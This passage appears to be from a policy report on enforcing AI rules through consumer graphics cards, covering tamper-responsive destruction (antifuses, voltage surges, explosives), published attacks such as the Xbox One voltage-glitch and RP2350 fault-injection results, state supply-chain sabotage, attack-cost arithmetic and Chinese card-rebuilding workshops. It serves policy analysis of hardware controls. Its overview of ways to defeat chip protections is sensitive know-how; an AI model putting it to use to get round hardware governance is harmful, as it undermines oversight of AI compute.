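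Encrypted firmware has a similar weakness. Petrie and Aarne warn that a single leaked copy could unlock many cards. Signature checks would not help, because the leaked firmware is genuine. The problem is worse for gaming cards, since every card of a model can run the same firmware. If someone posted the file online, the manufacturer could not take it back.

O'Gara and colleagues also suggest deleting data specific to each chip, such as the calibration constants that correct for small manufacturing differences in its input and output connections. Leaking one card's constants would not reveal another's. But many fast connections already retune themselves at start-up, so this would work only with constants the owner could not measure without the factory's equipment.

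### Blowing fuses and antifuses

Blowing fuses physically changes the chip, so reloading firmware cannot reverse it. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) describes an IBM coprocessor that can wipe its sensitive data and burn fuses when its shell detects tampering. This protects the keys, but an attacker can still open the chip and study its circuits. That matters much more to a company worried about copied designs than to a regulator who only wants the chip to stop working.

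Petrie and Aarne propose antifuses, which start disconnected and form a permanent connection when the chip applies a high voltage. Designers would spread thousands or millions through the accelerator, which would work only when the antifuses were in the right state. Tampering would connect so many of them that the chip could never run again. An attacker with an ion beam might repair a few, but repairing thousands across a working chip would be a huge task.

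Programming antifuses takes little energy. If each took one microjoule, a million would take one joule, which a small capacitor can hold. Time is the tighter limit. If each took ten microseconds and the chip programmed them one at a time, a million would take ten seconds, while 10,000 would take a tenth of a second. Programming many at once would be faster but would need more current.

For a home card, antifuses seem to be the best permanent response. They disable the silicon without a fire or flying fragments, and the owner can't undo the damage by restoring a file. But they have to be designed into the chip, so they could not protect cards that people already own.

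Permanent damage also makes failed attacks expensive. If each attempt to bypass the protection succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost in cards is

*cost per unlocked card* = *price of a card* / *p*.

If 20% of unlocking attempts succeed, each unlocked card costs as much as five ordinary ones. Someone who owns one card has an 80% chance of losing it, which would deter most owners. But *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* points out that attackers often have more than one chip. A workshop that unlocked cards for customers could practice on broken or second-hand ones, and if its success rate reached 90%, losses would add only about 11% to the cost of each unlocked card.

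### Applying excess voltage

A capacitor can store energy while the card runs normally and release it as a damaging voltage after an alarm. Petrie and Aarne consider this a good option for existing accelerators, because it needs only fairly simple additional circuits and no change to the main die. The stored energy is

*E* = ½*CV*²,

where *C* is the capacitance and *V* the voltage. The amount of energy matters less than how it reaches the chip. An RTX 5090 card drawing 575 watts already uses more than half a joule every millisecond. What breaks the transistors is a voltage above the level they can withstand.

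This response does not necessarily destroy information. The surge might ruin the circuits that read a fused key but leave the fuses visible to a laboratory, and separate memory chips might survive it. The card should therefore erase its keys first, which would delay the surge by much less than a millisecond. The capacitor is also outside the chip, so an attacker who reached it unnoticed could disconnect it.

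### Heat, shattering and explosives

Much of the early work on destroying chips was military. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a program called Vanishing Programmable Resources (VAPR) to develop electronics that performed about as well as commercial ones but could physically disappear. DARPA's *Vanishing Programmable Resources* explains that armies can't track and recover every sensor and radio they leave on a battlefield, and that an enemy might use the devices or learn from their technology.

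DARPA awarded IBM $3.5 million to develop chips that would shatter on command, according to Defense One's *DARPA aims to turn computer chips into dust* (2014). PARC, Xerox's research laboratory, built circuitry on a panel of toughened glass that broke into thousands of pieces. Fortune (2015) put DARPA's budget for the program at about $18 million and suggested that the panel could hold encryption keys. Glass would be a poor base for a GPU, though, because silicon conducts heat more than a hundred times better.

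A team from Cornell University and Honeywell Aerospace found a way to vaporize circuits without releasing harmful by-products, according to The Engineer's *Technique triggers electronic circuits to self-destruct*. Researchers in Saudi Arabia started with the type of silicon circuit used in ordinary processors and memory, and could destroy it remotely in a few tens of seconds, according to KAUST's *Self-destructible electronics is a Mission Impossible no more* (2017).

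The flexHEG proposals favor a faster method. The original memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), required that any bypass of the checks leave the device permanently inoperable. It gave nanothermite, a reactive material that produces intense heat after a small electrical pulse, as an example of a self-disabling mechanism. Petrie and Aarne describe this approach as more experimental than capacitors or antifuses. *Developing a highly responsive miniaturized security device based on a printed copper* reports an add-on module that used a related material to break up a memory chip in less than a millisecond. The module needs no special chip design, but the result may not carry over to a large GPU under a heavy metal cooler.

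The most direct evidence about GPUs comes from Mehmet Sencan's talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), given at the BSides Las Vegas security conference. Sencan reported eight tests of commercial detonators and other explosives on Nvidia P100s, an older data-center accelerator. Four tests destroyed the GPU, and two of those pulverized it. One only knocked the chip loose, and the other three left it intact or had no clear effect.

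Sencan concludes that detonators, at about $9 each, can reliably destroy a GPU if correctly installed. The tests show that destruction is possible, but not that it is reliable, because the setups varied and hardly any were tested more than once. To be 95% confident that one design failed less than 1% of the time, engineers would need about 300 tests in a row without a failure, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, and each test would use up a GPU. A partial failure could be serious, because a chip that had merely come loose might still contain readable keys, and a skilled repairer might be able to remount it.

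### Acting before the attacker does

To work, the whole system has to satisfy

*detection time* + *response time* < *time the attacker needs to disable the response*.

The speed of a charge that acts in under a millisecond matters little if the sensor is slow. The radio sensor tested by Staat and colleagues needed about 2.5 seconds, even with laboratory equipment. KAUST's method would add tens of seconds, during which an attacker might cut its power.

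The system also needs its own energy when the card is unplugged. The flexHEG memo suggests batteries, power during shipping, or a fail-safe that uses energy to hold the destructive part back. The fail-safe would destroy the chip when power ran out, so an attacker would gain nothing by waiting for the battery to die. However, an honest owner could also destroy the chip by leaving the card unplugged for too long.

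O'Gara and colleagues suggest letting several sensors and responses trigger one another, so that attackers can't study each one separately. This should make the system harder to defeat, but it would also give a faulty sensor more ways to destroy a healthy card.

### Keeping the trigger inside the enclosure

VAPR's designers wanted to be able to trigger their devices remotely. Defense One lists radio commands, timers and changes in the surroundings as ways to set them off. Petrie and colleagues, by contrast, would keep flexHEG's tamper detection and response entirely separate from its checking processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

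A remote trigger would be dangerous because anyone who stole the right key, or found a flaw in the software that checked it, could destroy every connected card at once. A government could do the same to a rival country's cards. Petrie and Aarne also warn that states might add backdoors to flexHEG hardware to sabotage accelerators on a signal or at a set time. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* similarly objects that kill switches create single points of failure. Sealing the trigger largely answers this objection for self-destruction, although it can't protect against a backdoor built into the trigger itself.

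Because of the separation, the authority could not destroy a card whose license had expired or whose owner had run a forbidden model, so those cases would need a reversible shutdown. The manufacturer also could not switch off a faulty trigger remotely. If a batch of cards had oversensitive sensors, the manufacturer would have to recall them, because attackers could exploit any channel for updating the trigger.

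Sealing also can't remove every outside influence, because the sensors have to respond to physical conditions. Suppose a card destroys itself when it gets too hot. Malware on the owner's computer could stop the fans and give the GPU heavy work, which might set off a badly designed sensor without sending the trigger any command. The designer could prevent this by making the card shut down well below the alarm temperature, or by raising the alarm threshold. However, *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches* points out that high thresholds let attackers experiment more without causing self-destruction.

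### Explosives in people's homes

Sencan's team had federal, state and local permits and a licensed specialist to handle the explosives, and a household would have neither. The talk lists what an organization using detonators might need, including storage permits, staff training, shipping tests, containment and a disposal procedure. Sencan hopes to develop sealed units that people could transport and use without a license, and argues that a design safe enough for an ordinary computer would pass the necessary tests. That is plausible, but the tests on P100s did not include such a unit.

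The closest precedent is the car airbag, which puts a small explosive or gas-generating charge in millions of consumer products. International transport rules treat approved airbag modules more leniently than ordinary explosives. But mechanics normally install and remove airbags, while graphics card owners open their computers themselves, clean the coolers and post used cards to strangers. The charges can also become dangerous with age. After years of heat and humidity, some airbag inflators made by the Japanese company Takata exploded with too much force and killed people, and tens of millions of inflators were recalled.

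Even a very low false-alarm rate would be unacceptable. At the earlier example's rate of one false alarm per 100,000 card-years, about 100 out of ten million cards would ignite or explode each year without any tampering. If the mechanism also fired whenever its power ran out, dead batteries would be far more dangerous than false alarms. If 1% of the cards lost battery power in a year, about 270 would destroy themselves every day, some of them in bedrooms or delivery vans. Reactive heating might be safer than a detonator because it throws fewer fragments, but it could ignite the plastic around the card or the dust that often collects in the case.

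Manufacturers would also face large legal claims. In the United States and the European Union, a company can be liable for injuries from a defective product even if it was not negligent. An injured owner could argue that the manufacturer had safer ways to disable the card, such as erasing its keys or blowing antifuses. A warning on the box would be little defense against a claim by a neighbor or a delivery driver.

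Someone might also trigger a card's tamper response on purpose. With key erasure, a malicious visitor who drilled into the enclosure could only break the card. An explosive response could injure anyone nearby, and malware that could trigger it indirectly could also hurt people. Criminals could also buy or steal cards for their explosive parts, which governments normally strictly control.

Sencan argues that some of these risks are worth accepting because physical destruction protects better than zeroization against laboratory attacks, such as extracting a key with a laser, and against tampering between the factory and the customer. Destruction could make sense for a few very valuable accelerators in guarded buildings or supervised shipments. Most owners of gaming cards have no laboratory, so explosives would add little protection beyond what antifuses could provide.

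## What attackers can do, from a workbench to a state

How much protection a card needs depends on what it costs to defeat the protection. No one sells a graphics card that enforces rules on AI models, so no one has attacked one. The closest evidence comes from games consoles and microcontrollers, whose makers also tried to stop owners from running unapproved code.

### The Xbox One

Fault injection causes an error in a chip at a chosen moment, for example by briefly lowering its supply voltage. The attacker needs a workbench and access to the device's circuit board, but not a chip laboratory.

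Microsoft's Xbox One, released in 2013, was one of the hardest consumer devices to attack in this way. Hobbyists had broken its predecessor, the Xbox 360, by disturbing the chip's reset signal. In the Xbox One, Microsoft had a separate security processor control start-up and removed the openings earlier attacks had used. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* lists other defenses, including two signatures on the boot code, hardware that isolates regions of memory, and random delays that make attacks harder to time. The boot ROM holds only about 19 KB of executable code, so Microsoft could review it closely. Years after the launch, Xbox engineers still called the console "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced," according to TechSpot.

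These defenses held until March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss. It uses two precisely timed voltage drops during start-up. One disables the memory isolation, and the other makes the security processor run the attacker's code before it checks any signatures. The attacker can then run unsigned code at every level and decrypt the console's games and firmware (Schneier, 2026, *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*).

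Bliss took a huge number of attempts. Semiconductor Engineering puts the success rate of each voltage drop at about 1%, so both work together about once in

1 / (0.01 × 0.01) = 10,000 attempts.

That is the rate with good settings, and finding those settings took millions of restarts. If each restart took one second, a million would take about 12 days. Once the settings were known, an attack would succeed in just under three hours on average. A machine can do all of this unattended, so a low success rate gives little protection if the owner can restart the device without limit. A designer could make the chip wait longer after each failed start, as phones do after wrong passcodes, but an honest owner with a faulty power supply would have to wait too.

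According to Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived* (2026), the attack requires changes to the hardware and works only on the 2013 model, not the later Xbox One S or X. KitGuru adds that it doesn't affect the current Xbox Series consoles. Microsoft's protection outlasted the product's commercial life, an excellent result for a device in millions of homes. However, Microsoft can't fix the 2013 consoles, because the boot ROM is part of the silicon. TechSpot mentions speculation that developers might build a modchip, a small add-on board that carries out the attack automatically. Owners would then need only the board and someone to fit it.

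The Xbox One may also have had fewer determined attackers than a restricted graphics card would. Microsoft offered a developer mode that let owners run their own programs, so hobbyists had less reason to break the main system. A card that refused to run popular AI models would give its owners a strong reason to attack it.

If all graphics cards shared a secret, such as a key for decrypting firmware, an attacker would have to use the same kind of attack only once to extract it. To break a rule, such as one against running unapproved firmware, an owner would have to repeat the attack every time the card started, because the boot ROM itself would not change. A modchip could do that, but each card would need one.

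### Raspberry Pi's RP2350

In August 2024, Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, launched the RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar. It has secure boot, circuits that detect voltage glitches, and a coprocessor that helps catch faults. Soon after the launch, the company offered $10,000 to the first person who could read a secret from the chip's fuse memory within a month. Nobody succeeded, so it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced four valid entries, and the company paid each winner the full $20,000. A team that the company had hired separately found another weakness. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes all five attacks, which are the WOOT results mentioned earlier.

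| Attack | Access needed | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage fault while the chip reads its fuses | A power pin | Reopened a locked debugging port | New silicon |
| Voltage fault during a restart | The supply voltage | Ran unsigned code | A permanent setting, or new silicon |
| Laser pulse before the signature check | The exposed back of the chip | Ran unsigned firmware | New silicon |
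| Electromagnetic pulses during start-up | A coil above the chip | Gave access to protected fuses | Disabling updates over USB, or new silicon |
| Imaging with an ion beam | An opened chip in a laboratory | Read fuse bits in pairs | Storing secrets in a different form |

None of these attacks was quick. Marius Muench, who found the restart attack, worked on it for several months and hit many dead ends. But Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated its glitch detectors, the difficulty of causing several faults in one attack, and the cost of using a laser. The hired team found that the detectors, at their highest sensitivity, caught many voltage glitches but missed enough to make an attack feasible. Laser and electromagnetic pulses can go undetected because they disturb only a small part of the chip.

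Equipment for these attacks is also getting much cheaper. According to *Fraktal Unveils a Low-Cost Open Source Raspberry Pi Pico-Powered Laser Fault Injection*, laser equipment used to cost hundreds of thousands of euros, and a Finnish security company has now published a design that costs less than $500 to build. The cost of recording memory traffic fell in a similar way before TEE.fail. Chips sold specifically for security are vulnerable too. In *DeepCover DS28C36*, Abdellatif and Hériveaux used two laser faults against an authentication chip found in a cryptocurrency wallet. A graphics card can stay in use for ten years, so its designer has to allow for attack tools becoming far cheaper after it goes on sale.

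Aiming a laser at one circuit in a modern GPU would be harder. The RTX 5090's die has about 120 transistors per square micrometer, so a laser spot one micrometer across would cover roughly 100 of them. An attacker doesn't always have to hit a single transistor, but hitting so many at once makes it harder to cause one useful error without crashing the chip. The power supply is easier to reach because it is on the exposed circuit board, and dropping the voltage requires no aiming.

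Raspberry Pi released a corrected chip in July 2025. The company's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* explains that installing new boot code required changing the chip's wiring layers. Raspberry Pi stopped making the old version and withdrew the unsold stock, but it had already sold more than half a million of its own Pico 2 boards, besides the chips in other companies' products. Chips already sold can't receive the new boot code. Permanently changing a setting on an existing chip also helps against two of the attacks, but the owner of a graphics card could refuse an update that made such a change.

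The company then offered another $20,000 to anyone who could find the chip's encryption key by measuring its power use. After almost six months without a winner, it made the contest easier by disabling some of the defenses and extended the deadline to October 31, 2026, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*. The lack of a winner in those first months is a good sign for careful cryptographic design, even in a very cheap chip. But attackers would put much more effort into unlocking a million graphics cards than into winning $20,000.

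### What a state's laboratory adds

A state can use the equipment chipmakers use to find faults in their own products. With it, specialists can open the package, rewire the chip with an ion beam, image it layer by layer to work out its design, and read signals from a running circuit with a laser.

Some of this is documented outside government. In the RP2350 contest, the security company IOActive used an ion beam to image the chip's antifuses. Petrie and Aarne propose spreading the same type of memory through an accelerator as a way to disable the accelerator. IOActive could tell whether at least one of two neighboring bits was set, but not yet which one. It believes the method applies to all antifuse memory, although it had tested only this chip. The method threatens secret keys stored in antifuses, but the result does not show that anyone could repair thousands of antifuses after a card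 had used them to destroy itself.

Using a PUF instead would not fully solve the problem. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker could still read the key with fine probes or a laser while the chip uses it.

Changing a modern chip is harder than reading it. Petrie notes that in processes below 7 nanometers, the features are smaller than most common ion-beam tools can resolve. The RTX 5090's die is made in such a process. Some edits may still be practical because the upper layers of wiring are much coarser than the transistors, and a state could buy or build better tools.

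Estimates of how well states could defeat a complete tamper-responsive enclosure rest on judgment. Petrie and Aarne think states can likely compromise the best current enclosures, but find the cost of each additional device hard to estimate. They don't cite a case of a state doing so, and nobody has publicly broken the top-rated devices. They also mention rumors of US government projects with more advanced defenses. It seems sensible to assume that a determined state could open one enclosure, but no public evidence shows what it would cost to open ten thousand.

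### Interference before the card is sold

One change to a design or factory can affect an entire production run, so a state may not need to attack finished cards. Ansari therefore worries more about the supply chain. Under a treaty, the inspected states might even help design the hardware. Petrie and Aarne suggest that such a state could make an enclosure vulnerable to a particular kind of laser, or arrange circuits to interfere with each other under conditions that only it knows. An auditor could easily mistake either weakness for an ordinary design flaw.

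States have interfered with equipment in this way before, mainly to spy. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened encryption machines to other governments for decades. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden described US intelligence staff intercepting network equipment in transit and installing surveillance devices. No public case involves a state sabotaging AI chips to escape its own promises. The inference that states might do so is reasonable because the skills are much the same.

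Attackers can also steal signing keys. Criminals stole two from Nvidia in 2022, though neither could sign GPU firmware. The creators of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, had signed parts of it with keys stolen from two Taiwanese chip companies. A government can also put legal pressure on a company in its territory to sign software. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI by producing software that would remove protections from a locked iPhone. The phone would run the software only if Apple signed it. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after someone else unlocked the phone, so the courts never settled whether the government could force Apple to comply. A government in a country with less independent courts might simply order the manufacturer to sign.

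An employee could provide the same access by copying a key, leaking a design or leaving a mistake in the code. Petrie and Aarne expect that a company evading domestic rules would involve only a few trusted people, because others might report it. They compare this with Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped rig cars to pass emissions tests. The cheating there continued for years before outside researchers exposed it, which makes the example less reassuring. Petrie and Aarne think a state could use hundreds of specialists in secret, and thousands if it no longer cared about secrecy.

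### The cost of unlocking many cards

For *N* cards,

*total cost* = *F* + *cN*,

where *F* is the fixed cost of finding and developing the attack and *c* is the cost of applying it to each card. The average cost per card is therefore *F*/*N* + *c*. The table assumes that developing each attack costs $1 million. These figures are invented to show the effect of scale and are not estimates of real attacks.

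| Attack | Extra cost per card | Average for 100 cards | Average for 10,000 cards | Average for 1,000,000 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that anyone can download | $0 | $10,000 | $100 | $1 |
| A modchip, including fitting | $200 | $10,200 | $300 | $201 |
| Laboratory work on each chip | $20,000 | $30,000 | $20,100 | $20,001 |

The software attack is a class break, meaning that once someone has developed it, it works on every card with the same flaw. An attack that needs laboratory work on each chip stays expensive per card, however many cards the attacker has.

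An attacker may also be able to reuse someone else's work. According to KitGuru, Gaasedelen was motivated by the technical challenge and by keeping the Xbox One usable over the long term, not by piracy. Gaasedelen presented the results publicly, so others can build on years of work without repeating it. For a hobbyist who downloads a finished tool, the fixed cost *F* is effectively zero.

An attacker who does pay the fixed cost makes a profit only if unlocking a card adds more value, *V*, than the average cost:

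*V* > *F*/*N* + *c*, or *N* > *F*/(*V* − *c*) when *V* is greater than *c*.

The price of a card is a useful upper limit on *V* for ordinary buyers, because nobody would pay $20,000 to unlock a card if an equally good unrestricted one cost $6,000. In September 2026, custom RTX 5090 cards started at about $6,000 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba*. If unlocking a card added the full $6,000, a workshop using the modchip in the table would break even at

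1,000,000 / (6,000 − 200) ≈ 172 cards.

The laboratory attack would never break even. A designer who wants to stop workshops therefore has to make every attack, not just the first, cost more than an unrestricted card.

The price of a card is a poor guide to what a state would pay, because export controls may prevent it from buying unrestricted cards at all. Petrie's typical attacker, a secret project with $1 billion, could spend $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips. At the table's prices, laboratory work on all of them would cost

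$1,000,000 + 10,000 × $20,000 = $201 million,

well within that budget. If each chip needed ten hours on a machine, 20 machines running continuously would finish in about seven months. Ansari's view that such work is too costly to repeat on thousands of chips could still be right, but it depends on whether *c* is closer to $20,000 or $2 million, and nobody has published a measurement for an AI chip.

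An attacker may need to attack only one card to steal a secret model from an enclave, and so pay *F* + *c* just once. The weights might be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so making each card expensive to attack would deter them much less.

### Workshops that rebuild gaming cards

Workshops in China already take apart gaming cards in large numbers. They move the GPU and its memory chips to new circuit boards, sometimes with more memory, to make the cards more useful in AI servers. They aren't breaking a restriction on AI models, but their work is good evidence of what skilled manual work costs.

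The RTX 4090, which Nvidia sold with 24 GB of memory, became a popular card to modify. Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules* describes how a technician called VIK-on moved the GPU and its memory to a new board and added memory from defective cards to reach 48 GB. The kit cost $142, but the work took special soldering skills and high-end tools. WhatPSU's *How Chinese Workshops Are Transforming GeForce RTX 4090 GPUs for AI Applications* puts the total for a do-it-yourself upgrade at about $430 before shipping. Maruccia's *Modders are upgrading Nvidia RTX 5080 cards to 32GB of VRAM* cites a Chinese technician who said in December 2025 that 32 GB versions of the RTX 5080, which normally has 16 GB, were also common.

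In October 2026, footage showed the same kind of work on something closer to a factory line. The Russian-language article *Вот куда уходят все (почти) GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) describes workers dismantling new RTX 5090s from several brands and moving the GPUs and memory to compact server boards. The memory apparently stayed at 32 GB, but the rebuilt cards had slimmer coolers, so more could fit in a server. The footage showed hundreds of cards, although Nvidia does not officially sell the RTX 5090 in China. The Geek's *Видеокарты RTX 5090 не достаются геймерам* relays an estimate by Tom's Hardware that Chinese workshops could be converting thousands a day, but notes that nobody has confirmed the volume. Even at 1,000 a day, the workshops would process 10,000 cards in ten days, and that is the scale at which Petrie's off-switch is meant to prevent unauthorized use.

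Protections on the circuit board look weak because a workshop that moves the GPU to a new board leaves behind any sensors, alarm circuits or capacitors mounted on the old one. Component pairing or a tamper-responsive enclosure might prevent this, but either would have to work against people who do these transfers routinely. Protections inside the GPU package are much less exposed, because these workshops move the package without opening it.

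The rebuilders also need suitable firmware. For the 48 GB RTX 4090, VIK-on used leaked, modified firmware. Maruccia thinks the people modifying newer cards are probably using information from Nvidia's 2022 breach. Leaked firmware can pass a signature check if Nvidia signed it, or if the modders changed only settings the signature doesn't cover. Firmware signing therefore hasn't stopped this trade, although it may still prevent changes that the leaked files don't allow.

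The listings for an RTX 5090 with 96 GB are harder to judge. One manufacturer advertised one on Alibaba for $3,888, less than an ordinary RTX 5090 cost in the United States. Tom's Hardware doubted the listing because it named an older type of memory whose chips hold too little to provide 96 GB on that board. The same article repeated a rumor that firmware for modified RTX 5090s had leaked a few months earlier. *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 получила 96 ГБ памяти* reports another listing, on the Chinese marketplace Goofish, with more plausible memory. Its photograph showed only one side of the board, which had 48 GB. The seller also offered board designs and modified firmware, but only to companies that signed a confidentiality agreement. VIK-on thought the firmware could be the main obstacle. Nobody had independently shown that the card worked.

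The profit motive is clear even if those listings are false. The RTX PRO 6000, which has 96 GB of memory and uses the same die as the RTX 5090, cost $16,000 in September 2026, about $10,000 more than the cheapest custom 5090s. A workshop that could capture most of that difference could spend thousands of dollars on each card and still make money. If restrictions on AI models created a similar price difference between locked and unlocked cards, the same workshops would have a reason to unlock them.

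### Making every card a separate job

The main defense against cheap attacks on many cards is to make the attacker start again with each one. For secrets, this means giving each card its own key. If a laboratory charges $20,000 to read a key from one chip, an attacker pays two cents per card when a million cards share that key, but $20,000 per card when each has its own. Unique keys don't help if the attacker makes the chip skip a check, because that attack needs no key.

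Redundancy can make skipping checks much more expensive. Suppose an attacker has to edit 5,000 of the security blocks in Petrie's off-switch, and each edit takes ten minutes. One chip would take about 833 hours, and 10,000 chips would take a single machine about 950 years. The edits also have to leave the chip working. If each edit has one chance in 1,000 of ruining the chip, the fraction that survives all 5,000 is

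0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

At that rate the attacker would ruin nearly 150 cards for each one unlocked. Better tools could improve these figures greatly, but they would have to be both faster and more reliable.

Ansari doubts that Petrie's allowance of 40,000 transistors per block leaves enough room for protection against glitches and power measurements. Experience with smart cards and payment terminals suggests that such protection takes substantial chip area and design work. The GPU seems to have room for it, though. If each block needed four times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would use 1.6 billion, or about 1.7% of the transistors on the RTX 5090's die. A mistake in the blocks' shared design remains the greater risk.

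Unique keys and redundancy don't protect against a backdoor added to the design, so Petrie would also image a sample of finished chips. If every chip has the backdoor, examiners need only one, as long as they can recognize the backdoor when they see it. If a factory alters one chip in 1,000, they would have to examine about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including an altered one, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. Examining that many would be realistic for a treaty between governments but very expensive for a line of gaming cards.

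### Covert and overt states

Ansari prefers tamper evidence because the protection then doesn't have to be perfect. Against companies and criminal groups, breaking the protection has to cost more than obeying the rules. Against a state, an attack has to leave evidence that others can find, for example by inspecting the hardware, cutting open sample chips or checking the chips on site against a registry. This is more realistic than requiring an enclosure that no state can open.

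It works only if the state has something to lose from discovery. For a covert state, the cost becomes

*F* + *cN* + *qL*,

where *q* is the probability of discovery and *L* is the loss that would follow, such as sanctions or the end of an agreement that the state values. In the earlier example, laboratory work on 10,000 chips cost $201 million. With a 50% chance of discovery and a loss of $10 billion, the expected penalty would add $5 billion. Inspectors could make the attack unattractive without making it any harder.

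Inspectors also don't have to examine every chip. If a state has altered 10% of its chips, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one altered chip, though the inspectors would still have to notice the alteration. Petrie and Aarne add that a cheater might tamper with a few chips and report them as lost. A few chips could be enough to steal a model, but not to run thousands of forbidden jobs.

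An overt state has already decided to accept the loss, so other countries learn nothing new from a broken seal. Its remaining costs are *F* and *cN*, and its only obstacles are the money and time needed to unlock each chip. Tamper-responsive enclosures and redundancy still help, because the state can't use a ruined chip and each month of laboratory work gives other countries time to respond. But a state that no longer needs secrecy can assign thousands of specialists to look for a class break. If they find one in the firmware, the state could unlock its chips much faster than a laboratory could edit them.

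Petrie and Aarne consider a system secure enough if breaking it isn't worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. As an example, they say that unannounced inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention made secret violations less worthwhile. The example is a poor one because the convention has no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons program for years after joining it. Tamper-evident chips would not have stopped such a program either, unless inspectors had been allowed to see them.

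Gaming cards would be especially hard to include in such a system because no registry lists their owners. The final buyers of the RTX 5090s that Chinese workshops rebuild are unknown, so an inspector looking for tampering would not know which data centers to visit.

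## Putting these protections on cards people own

Adding protections to new cards would make little difference while people could still use the unprotected cards they already own. The delay would depend on how soon manufacturers could redesign their chips, how many cards they sell each year, and how long owners keep them.

### How long old cards stay in use

Petrie and Aarne estimated the delay for data centers by adding two periods. They guess that adding flexHEG hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. They then used data from the research institute Epoch AI, which suggest that an old generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. Together these give

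(1 to 4) + (2.7 to 3.9) = 3.7 to 7.9 years,

counted from when the manufacturer starts work.

The second period is short because data center computing power grows so fast. The old accelerators still work, but they soon make up too small a share of the total to matter for training the largest models. That growth doesn't help with home cards, because each one runs a model by itself. A forbidden model runs just as well on an old card even when a hundred million newer cards block it, so the old cards have to wear out or be recycled.

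Replacing the cards people already own takes a long time. The best public data come from a monthly survey of players on Steam, the largest store for PC games. Nvidia's GTX 1060, launched in July 2016, was the most common card in the survey until late 2022. In 2025 the GTX 1650, from 2019, and the RTX 3060, from 2021, were still among the most common. The survey doesn't record when people bought their cards, so it gives only a rough idea of how old the cards are.

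Manufacturers shipped about 35 million desktop graphics cards in 2024, according to the market analysts Jon Peddie Research. If sales stayed at that level and the average card lasted seven years, about 245 million would be in use at any time. If owners also retired cards at a steady rate, the share still unprotected *t* years after every manufacturer switched would be

*unprotected share* = e^(−*t*/7).

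Half the cards in use would be protected after about five years, but the unprotected share would take 16 years to fall to 10%, or about 25 million cards. Design would add one to four years, for a total of 17 to 20. The seven-year life and the steady rate are assumptions. If every card lasted exactly seven years, the whole change, including design, would take 8 to 11 years.

Restrictions on new cards could also slow the replacement of old ones. Once new cards could not run some models, unrestricted cards would be worth more second-hand, so owners would have more reason to repair or sell them instead of throwing them away.

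### What one unprotected card can run

The size of model a card can hold depends mainly on its memory. A model's weights take up

*gigabytes* = *billions of weights* × *bits per weight* / 8,

so a quantized model with four bits per weight needs half a gigabyte per billion weights. The table leaves a quarter of the memory free for working data. To generate each token, a word or part of a word, an ordinary model reads all its weights once, so the top speed is the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights. Real speeds are lower.

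| Card | Memory | Bandwidth | Largest 4-bit model | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1650 (2019) | 4 GB | 128 GB/s | 6 billion weights | 43 tokens a second |
| RTX 3060 (2021) | 12 GB | 360 GB/s | 18 billion weights | 40 tokens a second |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 48 billion weights | 75 tokens a second |

Running such a model takes little skill. Gomes mentions Ollama and LM Studio, free programs that run quantized models on home computers, and the Qwen3.5 models, released in February 2026 with official instructions and compressed versions for local use.

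In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that one top gaming card could run models as good as the world's best from six to twelve months earlier. If that gap has held, an RTX 5090 at the end of 2026 can run models about as good as the best from December 2025 to June 2026. The practical gap is probably wider, because small models often do better on benchmarks than on long or unusual tasks.

Old cards also become more useful as models improve. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell by only about 30% a year, which accounts for about a factor of two in that drop. Most of the rest probably came from smaller models and better software, and people can use both on a card they already own.

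A single card is still far too slow to train a leading model. European Commission guidelines treat 10²³ training operations as one sign of a general-purpose model. At its peak 8-bit rate, an RTX 5090 would take about 3.8 years to reach that number and about 380 years to reach 10²⁵, above which the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk. Changing an existing model is much easier. Gomes cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards in minutes. Someone with one unprotected card can therefore download a capable model, remove its safeguards and run it offline.

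### The added cost

Petrie and Aarne offer a rough guess at how much extra AI developers would accept for flexHEG: 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level backing. The guess was for data centers. Applied to a $300 gaming card and to an RTX 5090 at about $6,000, it gives these amounts:

| Circumstances | $300 card | $6,000 card |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (1–2%) | $3–6 | $60–120 |
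| Required by regulation (5%) | $15 | $300 |
| High-level backing (20%) | $60 | $1,200 |

Firmware changes fit these limits easily. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy finding that a firmware update for location checks might cost less than $1 million. The checks would also need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. That is at most $12.5 million a year, or about 36 cents per card across 35 million cards. Circuits inside the chip would also be cheap to manufacture, since Petrie's off-switch needs only about half a percent of a large GPU's transistors.

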